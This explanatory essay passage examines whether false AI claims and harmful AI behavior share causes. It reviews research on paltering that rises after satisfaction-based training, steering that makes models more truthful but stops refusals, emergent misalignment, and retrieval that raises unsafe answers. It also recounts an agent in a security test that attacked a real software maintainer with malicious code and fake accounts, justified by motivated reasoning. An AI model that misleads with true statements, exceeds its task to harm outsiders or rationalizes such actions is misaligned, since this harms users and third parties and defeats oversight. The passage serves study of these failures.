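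Here p is the model's belief, from 0 to 1, and y is its claim, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The spread of the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of claims that are "true". The result r is a correlation, so it runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a shop's chatbot assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two vacuum cleaners having a dust filter, and 0.1 to each of two others. If it tells customers that only the first two have filters, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it instead says that one machine from each pair has a filter, the average probability is 0.5 both for the machines it says have filters and for those it says don't, so r is 0 and the index is 1, meaning its claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

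If the model claims a filter only for the two machines it believes lack one, r is −1 and the index is again 0. A model that consistently lies therefore gets the same score as an honest one, and Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to tell them apart. If the model claims a filter for all four machines, there is no second group to average, so the formula gives no score.

The index separates two errors that fact-checkers treat as the same. A model that sincerely reports a wrong belief scores low, while one that ignores its own beliefs scores high. Liu and colleagues' formal definition of hallucination can't capture this distinction.

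Liang and colleagues then tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of alignment training that rewards answers people rate highly. Two small Llama models played shop assistants, and the researchers controlled what information each model had about the cheapest product. When Llama 3 8B had no information about the feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after training aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after.

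The index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. This evidence concerns a particular kind of reward, and a developer who rated answers after customers had received the product might get a different result.

### True statements that mislead

Not all of the damage came from false claims. Liang and colleagues sort what they call machine bullshit into four main forms: empty rhetoric, weasel words such as "studies suggest", unverified claims, and **paltering**, which is misleading someone with true statements. Their example of paltering is a chatbot that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. A fact-checker would find the returns correct and pass the answer, even though the customer comes away with a false belief about the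 risk that the chatbot never stated.

After the training, paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping test and became the most harmful of the four forms. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form reduced the benefit people got from their purchases, holding the other three constant. The estimated loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5. In this experiment, a test that caught only false or unsupported claims would have missed the most harmful form.

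Paltering is hard to count, though. An AI model did the labeling, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. The raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When at least 80% of the raters agreed, the AI's labels matched theirs perfectly, so the clear cases are usable. This difficulty supports the argument for keeping "hallucination" narrow because false claims are easier to count.

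### Whether a new word separates the failures

Three answers can serve as tests of the replacement words: the *Pellworth* citation, the pitch for the investment fund, and the accurate but cruel advice about the father with dementia.

| Term | Invented court case | True but misleading pitch | Accurate but cruel advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Yes | No | No |
| Fabrication | Yes | No | No |
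| AI misinformation | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Undesirable output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bullshit (Hicks and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, like all output |
| Machine bullshit (Liang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |

"Confabulation" and "fabrication" separate epistemic from normative failures in roughly the same place as the narrow sense of "hallucination" does. "Undesirable output" and the Glasgow sense of "bullshit" remove that distinction, so neither is a good replacement for anyone who dislikes "hallucination" because it has come to cover insults and deleted databases.

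Liang and colleagues offer "machine bullshit" as an umbrella term for hallucination and sycophancy, so at the top level it merges failures that engineers may need to treat separately. Within that category, paltering has its own label. It is a failure of both kinds, because the customer ends up with a false belief and the chatbot has treated her as someone to steer rather than inform. But the term doesn't cover the advice about the father, since that chatbot was frank with the daughter and told her what it expected to work. It also doesn't cover the accurate advice on hiding a debt from a husband, because the chatbot doesn't deceive the woman, even though it may help her deceive him.

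Defenders of the old word reply that it is easier to define than to replace. Smith and colleagues list its familiarity as an advantage. The DREAM report concedes that published definitions are inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and looks for a stricter one. A new word would also need careful definition, as the conflict over "confabulation" shows, and it might not displace the old one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes "confabulated" quotes in a book and, in the next item, "AI-hallucinated quotes" in a news story, with no apparent difference in meaning.

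This reply works well for researchers, who can define the word in a paper and hold one another to the definition, but less well for newspaper readers, who won't see it. It also doesn't answer the objection about blame. Replit used the word correctly, in the narrow sense, for its agent's claim about the rollback, but customers could not tell from it why the company had sold an agent that could reach a live database during a code freeze.

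## Do false claims and harmful compliance share a cause?

Failures that look different sometimes deserve the same name because they have the same cause. Doctors once thought consumption, which wastes the lungs, and scrofula, which swells the neck, were separate diseases. Both turned out to be tuberculosis, and a doctor can tell from the shared name what to treat. If one mechanism led a language model both to invent *Pellworth* and to help a woman hide $30,000 of debt from her husband, a shared name for the two failures might be just as useful, even though the first answer is false and the second is accurate.

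A common cause wouldn't settle whether false claims and harmful compliance should share a name. Chickenpox and shingles come from the same virus but have separate names because patients need different care. Without a common cause, though, anyone who calls harmful answers hallucinations has to rely on a resemblance between the two failures, which is much easier to dispute.

One way to test for a shared cause is to change one thing inside a model and see whether false claims and harmful answers rise and fall together. This test is better than showing that the same models often fail in both ways, because a poor model may do badly at everything. Researchers have run several such tests since 2025, mostly on models far weaker than the best of late 2026, and the results conflict.

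### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University make the boldest claim for a common cause in *H-Neurons* (December 2025). A language model passes text through dozens of layers, each made up of thousands of small units called neurons, and each neuron adds a little to its layer's output. The team reported that a tiny share of these neurons is unusually active when a model gives a wrong answer.

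To find them, the researchers asked each model trivia questions ten times over. They kept 1,000 examples in which the model was right every time, and 1,000 in which it was wrong every time and never said that it didn't know. This excluded lucky guesses and one-off slips. Another model marked the words that carried each answer, such as a name or a date, so that filler like "The answer is" wouldn't blur the signal. For every neuron, the researchers then calculated how much it contributed at those words:

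contribution of a neuron = size of what the neuron adds ÷ size of the layer's whole output

Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false. Each neuron gets a weight, and training penalizes nonzero weights, so the classifier relies on very few neurons. The **H-Neurons** are the ones with positive weights, whose activity correlates with false answers.

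The team repeated the procedure on six open models, from Google's Gemma 3 4B, with 4 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion. The classifiers used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. They correctly sorted 70% to 84% of a mixture of right and wrong answers to trivia questions, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions, although the team had trained them only on trivia.

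Results varied more on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes an imaginary medicine. The classifiers for five of the models sorted 72% to 97% of those answers correctly, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B got only 43% right, which is worse than chance.

### Turning the neurons up and down

A neuron could predict false answers without causing them, so Gao and colleagues changed the neurons' activity while the models were answering. They multiplied the activity by a factor from 0, which silences a neuron, to 3. A factor of 1 leaves it unchanged.

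They expected this to affect more than factual errors, because they see a made-up answer as a form of over-compliance, or being too eager to please, which Musk blamed for Grok's posts. A person who asks a question expects an answer, and the model supplies one instead of admitting ignorance. On this view, a chatbot invents a court case for much the same reason it helps someone deceive a husband. Four tests measured how often the models went along with the user.

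| Test | What counts as compliance | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | Answering a question that assumes, for example, that cats have feathers | Epistemic |
| Misleading context | Answering from a passage that contains made-up information | Epistemic, though faithful to the source |
| Expressed doubt | Dropping a correct answer when the user says it seems wrong | Epistemic, through sycophancy |
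| Harmful requests | Giving harmful information in reply to 390 forbidden questions | Normative |

Compliance generally rose on all four tests as the researchers turned the neurons up, and fell as they turned them down. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, presumably in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, since the compliance rates are percentages. If so, tripling the neurons' normal activity added only about five or six points on average.

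The rise was also irregular. On false premises and harmful requests, some models became less compliant at intermediate settings before the rate rose again. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, gave in to doubt more often at first and then less often as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes a model's internal activity outside its normal range, with unpredictable effects. That is plausible, but some of the increases could then be side effects of the disruption too. Scaling random neurons by the same amounts would help show whether they are. The team used random neurons as a comparison for predicting errors, but describes no such comparison for these four tests.

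Only the last test involves a normative failure. The sycophancy test, for example, measures whether a model sticks to a correct fact, not whether it praises a daughter for shaming her father. In the misleading-context test, the compliance rate is the benchmark's accuracy score, because the benchmark treats an answer taken from the passage as correct. That would also be the better answer under Ji and colleagues' 2022 definition, and retrieval-augmented generation depends on models that behave this way. On this test, the neurons that supposedly drive hallucination therefore made the models more faithful to the passage.

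Gao and colleagues also found that the neurons exist before alignment training. Classifiers built on the finished chatbots could still detect wrong answers in the earlier versions, which had only learned to predict text, and alignment training changed most of the neurons very little. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that prediction alone produces errors. The name "over-compliance" fits less well, because a model that only continues text has not yet learned to help users. At that stage, the neurons may reflect something closer to a tendency to continue text plausibly, which later training turns into a tendency to try to help.

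### What the re-examinations confirmed

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues checked these claims in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), using two models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model of the same size. They confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict wrong answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier for Gemma scored 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

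They found much less evidence that these particular neurons are special. Across three sets of questions, the method selected 22 neurons in Gemma, and the activity of 19 of them closely tracked that of neurons it had not selected. Classifiers that penalize extra weights have a known weakness: when two neurons carry nearly the same information, they keep one and discard the other more or less arbitrarily. When the team repeated the selection on resampled data, it got partly different neurons, and no neuron appeared in the results for all three sets of questions.

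Cavus and colleagues then silenced the neurons. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 0.496 to 0.472, though it should have risen if these neurons cause false answers. Silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 0.482. They take the difference as confirmation that the neurons influence the model's answers, which is fair, but the effect was small and the opposite of what the name "hallucination neuron" implies.

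The procedure may explain the direction of the effect. Gao and colleagues altered only neurons with positive weights, whereas Cavus and colleagues counted every neuron with a nonzero weight, which could include some associated with true answers. Chance may also have contributed. In MedGemma, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 0.486 to 0.477, but silencing random neurons changed it more, raising it to 0.504.

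The re-examination did not cover sycophancy or harmful requests, so it neither supports nor undermines the claim that false claims and harmful compliance share a cause. It also did not test whether silencing the neurons harmed the models' general ability. Cavus and colleagues call that test the most important next step.

In an earlier follow-up, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, published in April, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers on six kinds of task in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One task was general trivia, and another was judging whether everyday actions are morally wrong, scored against the answers in a published test. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 when tested on the kind of task they were trained on, and 0.563 when tested on a different kind. The AUROC was 0.634 for classifiers trained on trivia and tested on moral judgment, and 0.601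 for those trained on moral judgment and tested on trivia.

Those figures are low, and Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single signature inside a model. But the trivia classifiers transferred better to moral judgment than to finance, science, law or computer code, and classifiers trained on moral judgment transferred best to trivia. This may reflect a weak connection between factual and moral errors, though differences in the tasks' formats could explain some of the pattern. Misjudging whether an action is wrong is also different from helping someone do it.

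When Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the neurons in three of the models, error rates changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They point out that the Tsinghua team measured compliance, not factual accuracy, so both results could be right. But if the neurons affect compliance without affecting factual errors, they can hardly be the common cause of both.

### More truth, less refusal

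The over-compliance theory predicts that making a model more truthful will also make it safer. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues found the opposite in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (October 2025).

The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a close relative of one of the Tsinghua team's models, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. One question is how long to wait before reporting a missing person, and the correct answer is that there is no need to wait. They trained a small add-on to the model using such questions paired with wrong answers, which gave them a single direction in the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity along this direction with a positive coefficient produced more false answers, while a sufficiently negative coefficient produced more true ones. They then gave the steered model two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench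 and StrongReject, and used a safety classifier to count the harmful replies.

| Steering coefficient | Correct on TruthfulQA | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A coefficient of −2 raised accuracy by about one percentage point and lowered safety by about two. At −5, the model was right nearly twice as often, though still wrong about three-quarters of the time, and it had mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Steering slightly toward falsehood, with a coefficient of 1, lowered accuracy to 10.7% and made harmful replies to AdvBench even rarer, at 0.2%.

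The steering probably did some general damage to the model but also had a real effect on refusal, and the table can't show how much of each there was. If the steering had only damaged the model, accuracy on TruthfulQA should not have risen. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the steered model's general ability, and some of its harmful replies open with garbled phrases such as "I'm'd be happy", which the unsteered model would be unlikely to write, though the text after these openings is mostly coherent.

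Better evidence comes from two methods that other researchers had already designed to make models more truthful, and had presumably tuned to keep them usable. One strengthens the parts of a model associated with true answers, and the other shifts the model's activity toward a "truthful" direction learned from examples. Both made Llama 3 8B more accurate and more likely to answer harmful requests.

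To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words influence the next one. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much less probable the model then found a wrong answer and a right one:

influence of a head = drop for the wrong answer − drop for the right answer

The drops are in log-probabilities. If the result is positive, the head was supporting the wrong answer, and the researchers call it a hallucination head. They identified refusal heads through a similar comparison between refusals and harmful replies. The two groups overlapped notably, and disabling the 20 most important shared heads made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests. The overlap may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers looked for refusal heads using 157 requests chosen because the model had stopped refusing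 them under truthful steering.

Even an overlap wouldn't amount to a common cause, because one attention head can carry several unrelated signals. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that these signals can be separated. They identified the features specific to refusal, then trained the model on common-sense questions while preventing the training from altering those features. The rate of harmful replies on AdvBench was 0.58% afterwards, compared with 2.88% after a standard form of the same training, and the model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose slightly. If one mechanism had produced both kinds of failure, it should have been harder to protect refusal without making the model less truthful.

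### Answering and holding back

The two teams' results may conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured truth differently. In the Tsinghua tests, a model often does well by declining to answer, as when it is asked to explain the cat's feathers, just as it declines a harmful request. TruthfulQA rewards a model for giving the correct answer, so steering toward a higher score could make a model more forthcoming about everything, including information it has learned to withhold.

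If models have something like a general readiness to answer, lowering it would produce fewer invented claims and more refusals, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw when they turned down the neurons they studied. Raising it could produce both harmful instructions and correct facts that the model had been suppressing, as in the steering experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues lean toward this view, since they argue that heavy-handed safety training makes models withhold knowledge.

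This explanation is untested and doesn't fit every case. A model that repeats its answer when a user doubts it isn't holding back, and neither is a model that rejects a misleading passage in favor of what it already knows. A direct test would apply both interventions to the same model, run all the tests from both studies, and count separately how often the model answers correctly, answers falsely and says that it doesn't know. Applying random changes of the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from damage to the model.

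If such a readiness to answer exists, "over-compliance" describes it fairly well, while "hallucination" describes only one of its results. But over-compliance would account for few of the failures that made news. Nobody had asked for Bing's declarations of love or Gemini's message to the student, and Replit's agent disobeyed an order, so if these failures involved compliance at all, they involved too little of it.

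### Where stereotypes and sycophancy fit

Sun, Lu and colleagues divide the failures differently in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a study of three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped features of a model's internal activity that respond to similar text and gave each group a label, such as "Country Identification" or "Legal-Moral Evaluation". Their main model had 270 groups. They then compared the groups' activity in good and bad answers.

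They conclude that sycophancy belongs with failures to refuse. In both, the model represents the content adequately but fails to control what it does with it. When the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, refused a harmful request, groups concerned with legal and moral evaluation were more active. When it failed to refuse, activity shifted to groups concerned with plans and procedures. They class hallucination with social bias instead, as a failure to select or combine information properly.

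This is evidence against the Tsinghua team's theory, which groups hallucination, sycophancy and harmful compliance together. It doesn't support a simple split between epistemic and normative failures either, because it pairs false answers with bias. But the division is less sharp than it sounds, because Sun and colleagues found that hallucination arises in two ways. On direct factual questions, the models failed to coordinate the features that retrieve facts. On TruthfulQA, they retrieved associations readily but didn't check them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to weak "evaluative control" and describe failures to refuse in very similar terms. They also chose the two categories and used language models to help label the groups, so the clear separation may partly reflect their expectations.

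The evidence linking bias to false answers is firmer. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, from August 2025, tested whether stereotypes make models misread a text. It used versions of short stories that differed only in the characters' social attributes. In one story, a neighbor has to calm another who is about to break a coffee table. The neighbor with post-traumatic stress disorder is the agitated one in one version, as a stereotype would suggest, and does the calming in the other. The model has to say who reacted violently.

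The test covered seven models, including GPT-4o mini and five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. All seven made the most errors when the story contradicted a stereotype and the fewest when it agreed with one. Of 105 comparisons across five kinds of bias, 85 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about five. The effect appeared only in what the researchers call "unfairness hallucinations", in which the model picks the character with the opposite social attribute, such as picking the neighbor with the disorder when the other neighbor was the violent one. Stereotypes had no significant effect on how often the models picked an irrelevant bystander. The models were nearly as confident in the unfair answers as in correct ones, so a detector that relies on low confidence would tend to miss them.

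In this experiment, one failure causes the other, rather than both sharing a cause. The model's stereotype leads it to contradict the story. When the story fits the stereotype, the model is right more often, partly because of that prejudice, so the stereotype would raise its score on a faithfulness test that used only such stories.

### Training on false advice

One connection between falsehood and harm is **emergent misalignment**, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. In June of that year, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* showed that training on incorrect advice has the same effect.

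The researchers, at OpenAI, generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in just one field made it broadly misaligned. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, some of which were cartoonish, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026) found the same effect in a much smaller model, OLMo 3 7B, after training it on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before the training, more than 95% of its answers to a set of test questions were acceptable. Afterwards, more than 40% were misaligned. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, but they also appeared in everyday advice about other people.

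*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that giving a model better examples of AI behavior when it first learns to predict text did not prevent this. All four of its models, including one that had behaved well until then, became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

Here, training on errors in one field produced wider misbehavior. But bad medical advice is harmful as well as false, so a model trained on it may be learning carelessness or malice toward the user rather than just how to make errors. Wrong arithmetic would be a cleaner test, because it hurts nobody. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions also strengthened a trait they labeled "evil". It also describes work which found that training on different kinds of bad advice changes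 models' internal activity in nearly the same way. That shared change would be a common cause, though of failures that somebody had trained into the models.

Ordinary hallucinations don't arise this way. The chatbot that invented *Pellworth* wasn't trained on fake precedents, and the evidence on emergent misalignment gives no reason to expect that a model that gets birthdays wrong will become cruel. The risk may lie in training a model to contradict its own beliefs, which *Knowingly Wrong*, from November 2026, argues can make it misaligned. A model that has never read someone's birthday has no belief to contradict when it guesses. The shop-assistant models that Liang and colleagues trained to please customers did have beliefs to contradict, because they kept claiming features that their own information ruled out. Nobody appears to have checked whether those models also became more willing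 to cause harm in other settings.

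## Do methods that reduce false claims also reduce harm?

Even if false claims and harmful behavior have different causes, the same method might reduce both. Developers can already reduce false claims, for example by giving a model documents to answer from or correcting its errors about its situation. If these methods also made chatbots kinder and agents less reckless, engineers would have a practical reason to treat both failures as one problem.

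Methods that reduce false claims sometimes reduce harm too. Suppose the parent of a six-month-old with a cough asks a chatbot what to give her, and it recommends a spoonful of honey. Honey can carry spores that cause botulism in babies, so doctors advise against it before a child's first birthday. A chatbot that consulted a pediatric guide would probably warn the parent instead. Soothing the baby was already the right aim, so the advice only needed a factual correction.

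Better facts would help the woman whose father has dementia less. The chatbot described the disease accurately, and a fuller description might only tell her which remarks would shame him fastest. A document with guidance on conduct, such as a caregivers' leaflet that recommended patience, could still help. But then the leaflet's author would have made the moral judgment, and the chatbot would be following it.

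### Documents and harmful questions

In the steering experiment, Llama 3 8B became more truthful but mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. That was a laboratory intervention, whereas retrieval-augmented generation is in everyday use, and companies adopt it largely to reduce hallucination. It seems reasonable to expect that a model that retrieves from trustworthy documents would also be safer.

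*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this with 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. Each model answered every question first on its own and then with five paragraphs that a search program had picked from English Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe. It made little difference whether the researchers told the models to use only the paragraphs or to add their own knowledge.

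Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. The share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 risk categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it.

Harmful content in the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs explains only a small part of this. Two models checked the five paragraphs retrieved in each case, and in 94.7% of cases they found no harmful answer in any of them. The table shows how often some of the tested models gave unsafe answers, depending on what the search found.

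| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The last three models are exceptions. Zephyr, which lacks safety training, was so unsafe without retrieval that adding it made little difference. Gemma looked safe because it handled documents badly. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions even when An and colleagues gave it paragraphs containing the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are encouraging because it had the highest accuracy on those harmless questions and still refused nearly all the harmful ones. A model can therefore use documents well and also refuse harmful questions, but being good at the first does not make it good at the second.

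The researchers read a sample of answers to see how safe paragraphs could lead to unsafe answers. Some models had used the information for a new purpose. One took a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS and gave advice on evading pursuit. Another took an explanation of how to counter climate change denial and wrote a speech promoting denial. The speech was misleading as well as harmful, so a method meant to reduce false claims had helped to produce them. Other models added dangerous details from their training, even when instructed to use only the paragraphs.

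An and colleagues suspect that the models put helpfulness ahead of safety in this setting. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse a question asked on its own, and a request to answer from five documents looks different enough that the training may not carry over. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that adding a single document could change a model's behavior and that adding more tended to make it worse.

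The rates also depend on what counts as harm. The 16 categories include unauthorized legal practice and tailored financial advice, and a tenant with a deposit dispute might welcome an answer that the judge would mark unsafe. An and colleagues concede that legal answers drawn from a library of statutes might be acceptable. Retrieval also had an incidental benefit, because text strings they had designed to break down a model's refusals mostly stopped working once documents were present.

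### When the library contains the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled more tightly which documents the models received. It tested five newer open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Each model answered under four conditions: without documents, with a document containing the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random harmless articles on subjects such as gardening.

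The models also answered ordinary questions, so we can compare the benefit of retrieval with its downside. Without documents, the models answered 4–10% of the ordinary questions correctly. With the right document, they answered 82–92% correctly, so retrieval greatly reduced factual errors. On the harmful questions, accuracy rose from 6–26% to 41–91%.

Those harmful answers became more accurate by any measure, which made them more dangerous. A model that makes up a weapon design has hallucinated, but the mistake may protect people. Correcting the design removes the epistemic failure and makes the normative one worse.

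All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained what the user wanted. When the documents were only on the same topic, three of the models gave unsafe answers about as often as they had without documents, or less often. The rate was still slightly higher than without documents for Phi-4 and clearly higher for Qwen 2.5. In one case, Qwen refused to answer a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given related articles, it noted that they lacked the information but listed steps anyway.

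So the effect An and colleagues found with safe documents is real but less general than their results suggested. The two studies used different questions, models and judges, which could explain some of the difference in their results. In the newer study, the three automated judges' ratings agreed only moderately but mostly showed the same trends. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms.

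Every model looked safest when given random articles, partly because a model may withhold an answer only because the articles don't contain it. When asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 without any documents declined and suggested contacting the authorities. When given gardening articles, it replied that the documents didn't mention the subject. Both replies withhold the method, but in the second case Phi-4 might have given it if one of the documents had described it. A developer who counted both replies as refusals would overestimate how well the model recognizes harm.

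### An agent that attacked a real person

Accurate information might seem more likely to prevent reckless actions than harmful answers, because an agent often acts on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. An incident in July 2026 provides an unusually direct test of this idea.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with the company's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched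 off.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrongly described the people it was targeting as simulated parts of the exercise. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, an action that results from such a misperception is hallucinated, and the natural remedy is to correct the misperception.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried that in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code, in a simulation with no internet access, and edited the summary of earlier work that it was relying on. The edits, up to 16 of them, suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

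After about four of the edits, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every observed run.

They then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, a drop that the facts alone had not produced. The researchers kept the 16 edits in place, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction would have worked without them. The instruction also didn't work every time, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that it would normally come from the user or developer, not a summary.

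The researchers attribute the false belief at least partly to the plan to attack. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such files too, so the file isn't evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning". If they are right, the model could still produce another excuse after one is corrected.

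This evidence has weaknesses. The replay was a simulation, so a model would have had some reason to doubt the edits, and the edited summary contained contradictory statements. The analysis also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect why it made its choices. But the model's answers to direct questions show that it could reach the right conclusion from the same summary.

Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between their answers and their actions was clearer with some wordings of the question than with others. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it was also more likely than the others to suspect that researchers were testing its conduct.

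In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so accurate information about how to get around them would presumably have led to more attacks.

### Guessing "she"

Stereotyping raises a different difficulty, because a more accurate model can be one that treats a minority worse. Some invented numbers show how.

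A model reads 1,000 short hospital reports, each about one nurse, and has to refer to the nurse with a pronoun. The nurses are 900 women and 100 men. Half of the reports in each group mention the nurse's sex, and the rest give no clue.

| Rule the model follows | Right | Wrong about women | Wrong about men | No guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "she" | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Follow the report, and otherwise write "she" | 950 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
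| Follow the report, and otherwise write "they" | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Always writing "she" scores 90% and is wrong about every man. A developer looking only at the score would see a fairly good model.

A remedy for unfaithful answers should produce the second rule. The model stops contradicting the report, which halves the number of errors. This helps the men who would otherwise have been affected, and it would also help with the stories in which models blamed the wrong neighbor because of a stereotype. But the remaining 50 errors still all affect men.

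The third rule is the only one that never gives anyone the wrong pronoun. But a test that gives a point for each correct pronoun and nothing for "they" would score it at 50% and the second rule at 95%, so a developer who used that test to train for accuracy would teach the model to guess.

Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalize wrong answers helps somewhat here. Suppose a correct pronoun scores one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "they" scores zero. If 90% of the nurses are women, writing "she" in the unclear cases scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average, so the model gains nothing by guessing. If 95% were women, the same guess would score 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, and the model would score best by going back to "she" wherever the report gives no clue. The penalty is the same whether or not the errors fall on one group.

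A developer who cared about that could count errors for men and women separately. Under the first rule, the error rate would be 0% for women and 100% for men, an obvious difference. But someone has to decide to separate the results by sex and decide how large a difference to accept, and the overall accuracy rate gives no reason to do either.

Some stereotyping involves no false claim. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot whether to hire a nurse named Daniel for a maternity ward, and an accurate survey shows that 30% of patients there would prefer a woman. If the chatbot advises rejecting him for that reason, the advice is unfair even though the figure is correct. Retrieving a larger survey would give a more precise percentage, and if the new figure were 40%, the unfair advice would look better supported.

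### Persuasion and accuracy

There is some reason to expect methods that reduce false claims to also reduce harm from persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then used tools to help check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

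Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate.

The amount of information apparently mattered most, and the false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. The most effective of eight instructions was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple request to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple request, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the strength of that relationship is very uncertain.

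If the relationship is causal, removing five false claims from a conversation would lower its effect by about 1.5 points, but replacing them with five true claims would not lower it. A model that never made a false claim could still overwhelm someone with accurate claims, or select accurate claims to mislead them, as in the paltering that Liang and colleagues measured.

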